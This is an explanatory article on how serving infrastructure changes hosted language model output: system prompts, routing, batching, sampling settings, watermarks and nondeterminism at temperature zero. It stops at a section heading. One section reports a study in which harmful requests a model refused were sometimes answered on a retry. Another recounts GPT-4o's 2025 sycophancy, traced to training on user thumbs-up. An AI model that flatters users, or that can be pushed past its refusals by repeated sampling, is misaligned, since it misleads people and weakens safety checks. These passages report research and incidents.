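# How the serving stack changes what a hosted language model says

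## What happens between a user's message and the answer?

A hosted language model is one that a company runs on its own computers and offers over the internet. Most people use one through a chat app such as ChatGPT or Claude. Developers more often use an API (application programming interface), which lets their programs send text to the model and receive text back. Both the apps and the API use the model's weights, a large file of numbers produced by training. Two services run the same model if they run the same weights.

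The serving stack is all the software and hardware between the message and the answer, apart from the model itself. It checks the account, assembles the prompt, picks a model and a server, turns the model's scores into words, and screens the input and output. Any of these layers can change an answer even when the model's weights stay the same, so a user who notices a difference often cannot tell what caused it.

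The order of the steps varies somewhat by vendor, but one message can show the usual path. Suppose a user types "What's the weather in San Francisco?", the example in *Tool use with Claude*, Anthropic's guide for developers.

### Before the model runs

The service first checks that the user's account may use the model and has not sent too much too quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the reference page for one of the company's strongest models, lists limits ranging from 5,000 requests a minute on one usage tier to 15,000 on another. Customers can also cap their monthly spending. Once they reach the cap, the API returns an error code instead of an answer, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. In a chat app, the subscription can also determine which model the user gets. When OpenAI revised its line-up in August 2026, free users got GPT‑5.6 Luna by default, while paying users could choose the stronger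 GPT‑5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026).

Next the service assembles the prompt. It puts a system prompt (instructions from the vendor or developer, which the user usually cannot see) before the user's six words, along with the earlier turns of the chat and descriptions of any tools the model may use. It combines all this into one text in a fixed format, the chat template, which marks where each turn begins and whose it is. Software then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words and the only units the model handles. Pan and Li (2025), in *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems*, note that some applications insert a large number of hidden tokens.

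The whole text has to fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill 922,000. Most requests are far shorter than this, though they still tend to be much longer than the answers. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) covers 6.12 billion requests to one hosting platform over twelve months. Its totals work out to an average of about 5,850 input tokens and 410 output tokens per request.

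Chat apps and APIs differ most at this step. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company starts every conversation in its apps with its own system prompt, which it revises from time to time, and that these revisions do not apply to the API. Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for current models. Some chats with web search turned off use this version, while other chats use versions that Anthropic does not publish.

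A model used through an API can still receive instructions that the developer didn't write. When a developer gives Claude a tool, Anthropic's API adds a further system prompt, which is 286 tokens long for Claude Opus 5.5 in the default setting. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reports something similar at OpenAI. He sent GPT-5 the words "current date" through the API and got the correct date back, which the weights could not have contained. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French, so his prompt had been added to the hidden one without replacing it.

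A safety classifier, a separate automated system that looks for prohibited content, may then examine the request and either let it through or block it. It sometimes blocks harmless requests. OpenAI states in its safety report on GPT‑5.6 that the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT‑5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that this extra blocking can hinder legitimate users, and it lets them retry the prompt on a less capable model.

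Some products also have a router, software that decides which model handles the request. In ChatGPT, GPT‑5.1 Auto sent each question to a quick model or to one that reasons for longer. The API had no such option, as Willison noted at the time. API developers name the model they want, but the name may be an alias. For example, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to GPT‑5.6 Sol.

A load balancer then chooses the machine. A popular service runs many copies of each model, and Nixon and colleagues counted 875,921 serving instances across 9,174 models in their year of data. A copy that has just processed the earlier turns of a conversation still holds the intermediate results and can skip that work. Keeping related requests together therefore saves computation, but it also loads the machines unevenly, which Nixon and colleagues call a fundamental trade-off. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling, describes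 a partial solution in which a less busy machine fetches the stored results from a shared memory tier. In either case, the machine that answers the weather question depends partly on how much other traffic there is at that moment.

### Inside the inference engine

On the chosen server, a program called the inference engine runs the weights on the chips. A language model produces one token at a time. If the text so far consists of the tokens x₁ to xᵢ, a pass through the weights gives the next one:

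xᵢ₊₁ = LLM(x₁, …, xᵢ)

The engine adds the new token to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

Within each layer of the model, an operation called attention relates the current token to the ones before it. Each earlier token has a key, a list of numbers that determines how much weight the token gets, and a value, a list of numbers that it contributes. Attention compares the current token's query q with all the keys K, turns the results into proportions, and uses these to average the values V. Pan and Li write this as softmax(qᵀKᵀ)V. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so the engine computes them once and keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache.

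The cache lets the engine continue a long conversation without reprocessing all of it for every word. Its size grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the number of layers and the width of the model, according to *LLMRunner* (2026), a paper on testing such systems. On a model named Hy3, one request of 64,000 tokens takes up 10 gigabytes, according to *Vesta*. The engine first fills the cache in a single parallel sweep over the prompt (prefill), so a long prompt mainly delays the first word. It then generates the answer token by token (decode), so a long answer mainly adds to the total time.

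Chips are most efficient when they work on many requests together, so the engine groups requests into batches. Early systems waited for every request in a batch to finish before admitting new ones. Current engines let requests join and leave at each step, and *LLM-Emu* (2026), a paper on simulating these engines, notes that the batch's shape therefore changes at every step. Batching does not mix other people's text into the weather question, but the size of the batch can change the order in which a chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, the results may differ in their last digits.

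Each pass ends with a logit, a raw score, for every token the model could produce next. A formula called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If there were only three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The engine could always take the top candidate (greedy decoding), but Pan and Li note that this can produce unnatural text. Most services use settings such as temperature to make the probabilities more even or less even, then draw a token at random according to them. Since every later token depends on the earlier ones, one unlikely draw near the beginning can change the rest of the answer.

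For the weather question, the model's output tokens may form a tool call instead of an answer. A tool call is a structured request to run something outside the model. In Anthropic's example, Claude calls a function named get_weather with "San Francisco, CA" as the location. The developer's program looks up the weather and sends a second request containing the original question, the tool call and the result, "15 degrees Celsius, partly cloudy". The model then writes its reply. Because the model reads the result as part of its input, the same question will probably get a different answer tomorrow, as it should if the weather has changed. For some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers, so the developer does not have to handle this exchange.

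A classifier may also check the output and can cut an answer off. The app formats the text that passes and displays it, usually while the engine is still generating the rest. The app sometimes adds elements of its own. In a sample chat that OpenAI published, a reply about a bicycle ride comes with a weather widget.

### Five things that determine the answer

These steps reduce to a short expression:

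answer = f(weights, text, decoding settings, numerical implementation, checks)

"Text" here means everything the model reads, including hidden prompts and tool results. The numerical implementation covers the chips, the engine's code, the precision of its arithmetic and the make-up of the batch. "Checks" are systems that act before or after the model. A vendor can sell the same weights as two products with different checks.

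Even if all five stay constant, the user may see two different answers to the same question, because the engine draws afresh from the same set of probabilities each time. This random variation doesn't show whether the service has changed. Circumstantial variation comes from load, from the server that happens to take the request, or from the company that hosts the model. Nobody chose it for this user, and it enters mostly through the numerical implementation. A misconfigured server can also cause it. Deliberate variation follows from somebody's decision to edit a system prompt, tighten a filter or send certain questions to a cheaper model. Routing is a slightly awkward case because it puts different weights behind the same product name, but the cause still lies in the stack, since nobody has retrained a model.

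The API that carries a user's message can change the answer even when the model, the wording of the prompt and the temperature stay the same. *OpenAI Responses API changes models’ behavior* describes a model that was fine-tuned, or trained further, to write ungrammatically. At temperature zero, almost 90 percent of its answers contained grammatical errors through the older of two OpenAI APIs, but only 10 percent did through the newer one. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that wide, and in another of the researchers' models the differing answers came back every time. The researchers suspect that the newer API may mark the user's and the model's turns with different tokens from those the model saw in fine-tuning, a change that a developer would not see in the words of the prompt. Only OpenAI could confirm this, and the effect was much weaker in the researchers' other models.

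### Flattery in GPT-4o, April 2025

A change in a model's weights can look just like a change in the serving stack. In late April 2025, ChatGPT began to praise users extravagantly and endorse their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this to a retrained version of GPT-4o, released on 24 and 25 April. Among other changes, the training had rewarded responses that got a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

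OpenAI's first remedy was to edit the system prompt, late on Sunday 27 April, without changing the model's weights. On Monday it began to restore the previous model, which took about 24 hours. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that OpenAI had told the model to "try to match the user's vibe" in the old prompt and told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery" in the new one.

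OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording had not caused the trouble, and Willison added a correction. The inference had been a natural one, and an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, had publicly suggested it. So when a new prompt suppresses a behaviour, that is weak evidence that the old prompt produced it. It is also unclear how much the edit achieved, since OpenAI's account includes no measurement and the rollback began within a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it would work on both training and system prompts in the longer term. The new wording seems to have lasted. In the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, a developer posted what looks like the hidden API prompt for GPT-5.2, a later model, and it contains the same phrase about flattery, though OpenAI has not confirmed the text.

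### What a dated version fixes

A model's name in an app does not reliably identify its weights. GPT-4o kept its name in ChatGPT through five major updates in about a year. The August 2026 update to GPT‑5.6 Sol applied only to ordinary chats in ChatGPT, while Work and Codex, OpenAI's products for longer tasks and for programming, kept the earlier version under the same name.

Vendors offer developers snapshots, which are model versions that do not change. The name of a snapshot often includes a date. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* reference page lists "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" beside the plain alias "gpt-5.5". Anthropic's model names have carried no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, but each still refers to one fixed set of weights, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. For earlier Claude models, the short names are aliases for the most recent snapshot. Willison (2025) recorded a June 2025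 comment by Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI, who said the company would release a changed API model under a new name. Sanders named one exception, "chatgpt-4o-latest".

A snapshot cannot fully guarantee consistent "performance and behavior", although OpenAI describes snapshots as a way to keep both consistent. The hidden date that Willison found changes every day, so the text the model reads changes too, whichever version the developer requests. Anthropic is more explicit about the limits. It does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model name, but it does change the surrounding request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic, which occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

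A vendor can keep a file of weights unchanged for years at little cost, but it cannot easily freeze the machinery that serves them, because all its customers share the servers, hardware gets replaced, and filters have to be updated against new attacks. A developer who requests a fixed version therefore controls the choice of weights, most of the decoding settings and the visible part of the prompt, and depends on the vendor for the rest. Anthropic therefore advises that if a previously stable model name starts to behave differently, the most likely cause is an infrastructure update.

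## How do decoding settings change what a model says?

Decoding settings control how the inference engine picks each token from the model's scores. They can make the same model sound terse or rambling, and on borderline requests they can lead it to help when it would otherwise refuse.

### Temperature

Temperature, written T, controls how strongly the engine favours high-scoring tokens. The engine divides every logit by T before it applies softmax:

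pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the text so far is "The sky is" and the model has only three candidates for the next token: "clear" with a score of 2, "blue" with 1 and "grey" with 0. The rounded probabilities are:

| Temperature | Scores after division | "clear" | "blue" | "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

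Temperature changes the ratios between the candidates' probabilities but not their order. "Clear" is 7.4 times as likely as "blue" at temperature 0.5, 2.7 times at 1 and 1.6 times at 2. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) explains that very high temperatures bring all tokens close to equal probability, while a temperature of zero gives the top candidate all the probability. Engines implement temperature zero as greedy decoding because dividing by zero is impossible.

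If the temperature is too low, a user gets stock phrasing, much the same story every time, and sometimes a sentence that repeats endlessly. If it is too high, the text contains odd words and can turn into nonsense.

### Cutting off unlikely tokens

A language model's vocabulary contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at most points in a text nearly all of them would be wrong. Each wrong token has a tiny probability, but the probabilities add up. If the wrong tokens have a combined probability of 1 percent at every step, an answer of 410 tokens (the average in Nixon and colleagues' data) has a 98 percent chance of containing at least one of them.

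Ari Holtzman and colleagues addressed this problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They found that methods which search for the most probable text produce bland, incoherent or looping output, and that the low end of the probability distribution is unreliable. They proposed nucleus sampling, which most APIs now call top-p. The engine ranks the tokens, keeps the smallest set S whose probabilities add up to at least p, and rescales them:

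p′ₖ = pₖ / Σⱼ∈S pⱼ for tokens in S, and 0 for all others

With top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 1, "clear" and "blue" have a combined probability of 0.91, which is enough to meet the cutoff. The engine therefore drops "grey" and draws "clear" with probability 0.73 or "blue" with 0.27. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that top-p sampling was the best method then available for generating long texts that people rated highly and that were about as diverse as human writing.

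Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, offered a theoretical reason why cutting off the tail works. A model can give a small positive probability to a token that could never occur in real text. They proved that discarding tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token is possible. Doing so may also discard some rare words that would have been fine.

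Top-k is a simpler cut-off that keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring tokens. *What Do You Get When You Cross Beam Search with Nucleus Sampling?* (2021) points out that it ignores how spread out the probabilities are. With k at 40, the engine keeps 39 poor candidates when only one word fits, and it discards good ones when hundreds would fit. Setting top-k or top-p very low has much the same effect as a low temperature, and setting either very high lets stray words through. The top-k operation itself can also be faulty, as it was at Anthropic in 2025.

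The order in which an engine applies these settings also matters. Google's documentation for older Gemini models describes top-k first, then top-p, then temperature, with defaults of 40 for top-k and 0.95 for top-p. With the same three candidates, top-p at 0.9 and temperature at 2, an engine that applies top-p first removes "grey" and then flattens the other two probabilities to 0.62 and 0.38. If the engine applies temperature first, "clear" and "blue" together reach only 0.81, so it keeps "grey" at 0.19. Two hosts could therefore run the same weights with identical settings and still produce different text.

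### The dispute over min-p

With min-p set to m, the engine keeps a token only if its probability is at least m times that of the top token. With m at 0.2 and temperature at 1, the threshold is 0.2 × 0.67, or about 0.13, so the engine drops "grey". The threshold is high when one token has most of the probability, so few tokens remain, and it falls when many words would fit, so more remain. Setting m close to 1 makes the output nearly greedy, and setting it close to 0 has almost no effect.

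Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed min-p, reported that it gave better and more varied text than top-p, especially at high temperatures. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues disputed this in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025). They reanalysed the original human ratings, reran the benchmarks, and found that min-p had no advantage over older methods given the same amount of tuning.

*p-less Sampling* (2025), which proposes a rival method, compares min-p with other methods on science questions. At high temperatures, min-p's answers varied less than those of most other methods, and the extra variety from those methods came with lower accuracy. This suggests that min-p limits the damage from a high temperature. It doesn't show that min-p beats a well-chosen top-p at an ordinary temperature, and on that question the critics seem to have the better case.

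### Penalties, biases and stopping rules

Repetition penalties lower the scores of tokens that the text already contains. APIs commonly offer a frequency penalty α, which grows with each use, and a presence penalty β, which applies once. If a token has appeared c times, its new score is

z′ = z − αc − β (with β counted only if c is at least 1)

Suppose "clear" has already appeared three times and the frequency penalty is 0.5. The score for "clear" falls from 2 to 0.5, and "blue" becomes the most likely next word, with a probability of 0.51. The penalty can break a loop, but some repetition is necessary. A penalty that is too strong makes a model replace names with synonyms, change a variable's name halfway through a program, or use too few common words.

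Logit bias adds a fixed number to the score of a chosen token. A bias of −2 on "clear" cuts its probability from 0.67 to 0.21. A very large negative bias bans the token, and a very large positive one forces it. Developers sometimes use this to suppress a word, but the bias applies to tokens. The same word with a capital letter or a leading space may be a different token, so a banned word can reappear in another form. A careless ban can also remove a fragment used in other words, which leads to strange spellings or roundabout phrasing.

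A stop sequence is a string of characters that ends the answer as soon as the model produces it. If a developer chooses a blank line, every answer ends after one paragraph. If the service fails to stop where it should, the model may write the user's next message.

An output limit, often named max_tokens, ends the answer after a set number of tokens. Anthropic says it does not pass this limit to the model, so the model cannot plan around it and the answer may stop mid-sentence. Anthropic also offers a "task budget", which does show the model a running count. A limit that was large enough for one model can be too small for another. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens in a new way, which can produce up to 35 percent more tokens for the same text.

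Hidden reasoning also counts toward the limit. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a request to Claude Fable 5.2 with a small limit can end after the model thinks but before it writes any visible text. The user then gets an empty reply, which is easy to mistake for a refusal or an outage.

### Accuracy and variety

Common advice is to lower the temperature for factual work and raise it for creative work. Recent evidence supports this only in part.

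Temperatures between 0 and 1 seem to make little difference to how well models recall facts. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared temperature 0 with temperature 1 on 1,094 questions about little-known subjects, using four open models and keeping everything else fixed. The share of complete answers changed by at most 0.46 percentage points in any model, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for instance, the share was 16.00 percent at temperature 1 and 15.81 percent at 0. The models mostly lacked the facts, which lowering the temperature could not supply.

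Accuracy suffers more in mathematics at high temperatures. Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025), in *Control the Temperature*, traced the loss to particular points in an answer where a wrong token, such as a wrong digit, can ruin what follows. Changing "so" to "therefore" does no such damage. They trained a small classifier to estimate the risk at each token, then used greedy decoding where the risk was high and a high temperature elsewhere. This gave a better balance of accuracy and variety than a single temperature throughout. An ordinary API request can't do this because it applies the same temperature to every token.

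A higher temperature can still help when a system draws several answers and needs only one of them to be right. Researchers call this pass@K, where K is the number of attempts. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) compares varying the temperature across attempts with using one temperature tuned to the number of attempts. The best possible mix of temperatures did better, but usually only modestly. A chat user who reads one answer cannot benefit from this, because there are no other attempts to make up for a bad one.

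Raising the temperature makes a model's output more varied, but some of the added variety consists of errors. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) found that the output of OLMo, an open model, was less varied than the text it was trained on. A temperature of about 1.9 closed the gap by one measure of variety, but the output still did not resemble the training data. More of it fell outside the range of real continuations, and a separate language model assigned it a lower probability.

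Changing what the model reads or writes before it answers may be a better way to get varied output than raising the temperature. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) took 15 samples per prompt at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and varied the language the model reasoned in. Mixing languages at temperature 1.0 gave about as much variety as reasoning in English at 2.0.

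### Refusals that depend on the draw

A model samples the tokens of a refusal just as it samples any other output, so the same borderline request can produce "I can't help with that" on one run and an answer on the next.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested how consistently models respond to the same harmful request. The study sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds (starting points for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 responses as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Averaged over the models, the five responses to a request did not all get the same label in 7.8 percent of cases at temperature 0 and 19.4 percent at temperature 1.

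Some of this inconsistency came from the judge. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those requests. The three-way labels also inflate the rate, because a change from refusal to partial help counts as a flip. Across all 20 combinations of temperature and seed, 24.9 percent of requests had mixed labels. That fell to 11.4 percent when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, and to 17.8 percent when he counted it as compliance. These labelling problems are less likely to explain the rise with temperature, because the same judge labelled the responses at every setting and the rate was higher at temperature 1 than at temperature 0 in all four models.

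The inconsistency was concentrated in certain subjects. Larsen found that 89 percent of the 112 copyright requests to Llama 3.1 8B were unstable, meaning fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable. Higher temperatures did not make the models more compliant overall. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0 percent, though Larsen suspects some of those responses were too incoherent to count as help.

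A user who asks again may therefore get help with something the model has just refused, even though no policy has changed. Among the 454 combinations of request and model that produced full compliance at least once, Larsen estimates that the median request would need two attempts. Those combinations were only 13 percent of the total, and the rest never produced full compliance in the tests. Larsen tested small models without a separate safety classifier, and the rates for large hosted models could be quite different.

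Safety tests that use one response per prompt are also less reliable at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority of five responses 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent at temperature 1. A tester who tries each prompt once at temperature 1, an ordinary setting, will misjudge about one prompt in ten.

### Forced formats

Programs that use a model's output often need it in a strict format, such as JSON, a standard way of writing structured data. An inference engine can enforce the format by masking, which means setting the probability of every token the format doesn't allow to zero at each step and rescaling the rest. For example, if the format allows only "blue" or "grey" as the state of the sky, the engine removes "clear", the most likely token, and the probability of "blue" rises from 0.24 to 0.73. The output is sure to be valid,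 but it may be an answer the model would rarely have given without the mask.

Masking also works one token at a time. It blocks tokens that can't lead to a valid answer, but it doesn't check whether the answer will be good. The order of the fields can matter too. If the format puts the answer before the explanation, the model has to answer before it has written out any reasoning.

Tam and colleagues argued in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that format restrictions lower accuracy on reasoning tasks and that stricter formats generally lower it more, though restrictions helped on some classification tasks. Engineers at .txt, a company that makes software for constrained output, replied that the comparison had used different prompts for free and structured answers. When they reran several of the tasks on one small model with better-matched prompts, the structured answers were slightly more accurate.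 The company has a commercial interest in that result, but its objection is sound, because accuracy lost to a poor prompt can be mistaken for an effect of the format. The size of the loss probably depends on whether the format leaves room for reasoning. Models that think before they answer can still reason freely if the engine constrains only the final answer.

Developers used to control the format of a reply informally by writing its first characters themselves, such as an opening brace, and letting the model continue. Anthropic now rejects requests that do this on Claude Opus 4.7 and later, and recommends its structured output feature or instructions in the system prompt instead.

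When forcing a model to use a format causes a mistake, the user is likely to see correctly formatted output with a wrong or oddly generic value. An output limit can still break the format by cutting the output off before the closing brace.

### Watermarks in the choice of words

A vendor can also use the choice of token to mark text as machine-made. Google's SynthID-Text does this without changing the model's weights. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which works like a knockout tournament. The engine draws several candidates from the model's probabilities. It scores each one using a secret key and the few preceding tokens, and the scores look random to anyone without the key. The engine then compares candidates in pairs, keeping the higher-scoring one each time, until one is left, and that becomes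 the next token. A detector with the key checks whether a text contains more high-scoring tokens than chance would produce.

A tournament with one match shows how this can leave the probabilities intact on average. Suppose "clear" has a probability of 0.73 and "blue" 0.27, and the engine draws two candidates. If "blue" scores higher, "clear" wins only when both candidates are "clear", which has a probability of 0.73², or 0.53. If "clear" scores higher, it wins whenever at least one candidate is "clear", which has a probability of 1 − 0.27², or 0.93. Each word is equally likely to score higher, so the overall probability of "clear" is the average of 0.53 and 0.93, which is the original 0.73.

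SynthID-Text also has a "distorting" mode that makes the watermark easier to detect but slightly lowers the text's quality, according to Nature Asia's summary of the research. To test the non-distorting mode, Google compared user feedback on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses with and without the watermark, and found no loss of quality. Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024) reports that Google had added the system to its Gemini chatbots earlier that year.

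A single reader is very unlikely to notice such a watermark. It can change which of several suitable words appears, but it has little effect where one continuation is nearly certain, as in a date or a line of code. This also makes short or highly predictable texts hard to identify as watermarked.

### Which models still accept these settings

Developers could once adjust temperature and top-p on nearly every hosted model, but several leading vendors have removed that control, especially on models that reason before they answer.

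Anthropic restricted developers' control over sampling settings in stages. Its Claude 4.5 models accepted either temperature or top-p, but not both. Since Claude Opus 4.7, setting temperature, top-p or top-k to anything other than its default returns an error, and Anthropic advises developers to guide the model through the prompt instead. In its guide to Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic also tells developers to omit all three settings.

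OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature and top-p unless reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model reasons, is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer that option. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so developers can't control their temperature. Astra also doesn't provide log probabilities, which would show developers how likely the other candidate tokens were.

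Google states that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests with custom temperature, top-p and top-k values but ignore those values, and that future generations will return an error. Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* describes the same treatment for that model. Frequency and presence penalties already cause an error on Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Google's document *Gemini 3.6 Flash*. The Chinese company Moonshot AI fixes temperature and top-p on its Kimi K2.6 model, with top-p at 0.95.

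One reason for the change is that low temperatures can interfere with hidden reasoning. Economist Writing Every Day's *Temperature vs thinking level for LLM products* (2026) explains that a lower setting on Gemini 3 can trap this reasoning in a loop or make the model's mathematics worse, which is why Google recommended leaving temperature at 1.0. The problem resembles the looping that Holtzman and colleagues described in 2019. One developer disagrees with the advice in the forum thread *Gemini 3.1 pro preview & temperature setting tooltip*, complaining that at 1.0 the model made many unrequested changes to code. That is one user's impression, but if the setting is fixed, such a user can only try a different prompt or model.

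A service can also mislead developers by silently ignoring a setting it no longer supports. Anthropic's API rejects a custom temperature for Claude Sonnet 5, so developers find out at once. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many vendors' models, says in its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* that it ignores the setting, so a developer who requests temperature 0 there gets the default sampling with no error message. Even on earlier models, temperature 0 never guaranteed identical outputs, according to Anthropic.

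## Why do identical requests at temperature zero get different answers?

Hosted models often give different answers to identical requests at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments*, put the same multiple-choice questions to five hosted models ten times each, with temperature at 0 and a fixed seed. On a set of 100 college mathematics questions, GPT-4o's text varied between runs for every question, and its chosen option varied for 50. The variation disappeared when the researchers ran one of the other models, Llama-3-8B, on their own chips without the usual speed optimizations.

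The likeliest cause is rounding, combined with the changing amount of traffic on a busy server.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. When a result needs more digits than the format allows, the computer rounds it, so the order of a sum can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post written by Horace He in September 2025, gives an extreme case, in which 1e20 means a 1 followed by twenty zeros:

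(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

In the first line, the computer can't store the 0.1 alongside such a large number, so it rounds the 0.1 away. In the second, the large numbers cancel before the computer adds the 0.1.

Language models commonly run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to about 1.0078, the next number after 1 that BF16 can hold. If it adds them to 1 one at a time, each is too small to change the total, which stays at 1. In 32-bit arithmetic (FP32), both orders give the same result.

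### What changes the order

A common but disputed explanation is that results vary with the timing of parallel work on a graphics chip (GPU). If each of the chip's many cores added its share to a running total as soon as it finished, the order of the sum would depend on which cores finished first. Yuan and colleagues wrote that parallel threads can give different results depending on their execution order, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes that passage as an example of the common view. Willison (2025), in a short note titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* after the post it discusses, says he had believed this explanation too but found the argument against it convincing.

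Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two large matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time, even though the chip used floating point and many cores. Letting cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish requires an operation called an atomic add, and a model's forward pass (one run through the weights to produce a token) typically contains none. There are usually enough sums for each core to compute whole ones by itself. When a program does divide a sum among cores, it can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed.

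A server that received exactly the same set of requests twice would therefore return the same answers. But a user controls only one of those requests. The rest come from other customers, and how many arrive determines the batch size, which determines how the chip divides up its sums. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues fit both this account and the older one, because they varied the batch size and hardware but did not isolate thread timing.

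### Batch invariance

A calculation is batch-invariant if the result for one request does not depend on the number or content of the other requests in its batch. Thinking Machines Lab identifies three operations in the forward pass that add up long lists of numbers and are not batch-invariant in standard code.

Normalization rescales a list of numbers according to their overall size, which the chip calculates by adding up their squares. In a large batch, each core can add up one request's whole list. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so a fast program splits each list among several cores and then adds the partial sums.

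Matrix multiplication also consists of long sums, and programs split them for the same reason. In addition, GPUs have special instructions that process a whole block of numbers at once. A small batch would waste most of a large block, so the program switches to a smaller block or to ordinary instructions, which may add the numbers in a different order.

In attention, the sum over earlier tokens gets longer as the text grows. Suppose there are 1,000 earlier tokens. A program can split the sum across four cores by giving each of them 250 tokens, but under different traffic it may use a different number of pieces. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the size of the pieces, for example at 256 tokens. The 1,000 tokens then always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232, however busy the server is. The engine must also lay out the keys and values consistently, or the sum will depend on how much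 of the conversation was already in the cache.

Making each operation batch-invariant does not guarantee identical answers. Engines have several kernels (small programs that carry out one operation on the chip) for the same operation, and they choose between them partly by the number of tokens in the batch. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that two kernels computing the same sum can round it differently, even if each is batch-invariant.

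### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave the open model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the other 992 must have diverged later into at least 72. With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 texts were the same.

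The fix slowed the engine. The company measured this on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with 1,000 requests for about 100 tokens each on one GPU. The open-source inference engine vLLM took 26 seconds in its default mode. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42.

### How a near-tie becomes a different answer

Most rounding differences have no effect on greedy decoding, because the top token usually leads by a wide margin. The choice changes only when the top two logits are so close that rounding reverses their order.

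Yuan and colleagues compare the next-word probabilities in two runs that had been identical up to that point. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" had 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" had 46.64 percent. The ratio between the two probabilities in the first run, 1.13, corresponds to a gap of 0.125 between the logits. That is the smallest step BF16 can represent for logits between 16 and 32, so a single rounding step could have closed the gap.

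After the split, the model is responding to different words in each run, so the texts can drift apart without any further rounding errors.

Rounding is more likely to flip a token in a longer answer. If it flipped one token in 10,000, an answer of 410 tokens would have a 4 percent chance of containing a flip, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning would have a 63 percent chance. Yuan and colleagues also found that the top two candidates are often very close in reasoning models. They tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the MATH500 set of mathematics problems, using 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, its answers diverged on more than 90 percent of the problems. In FP32, they diverged on 2.2 percent, but full FP32 takes about twice the memory and time.

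### How far benchmark scores move

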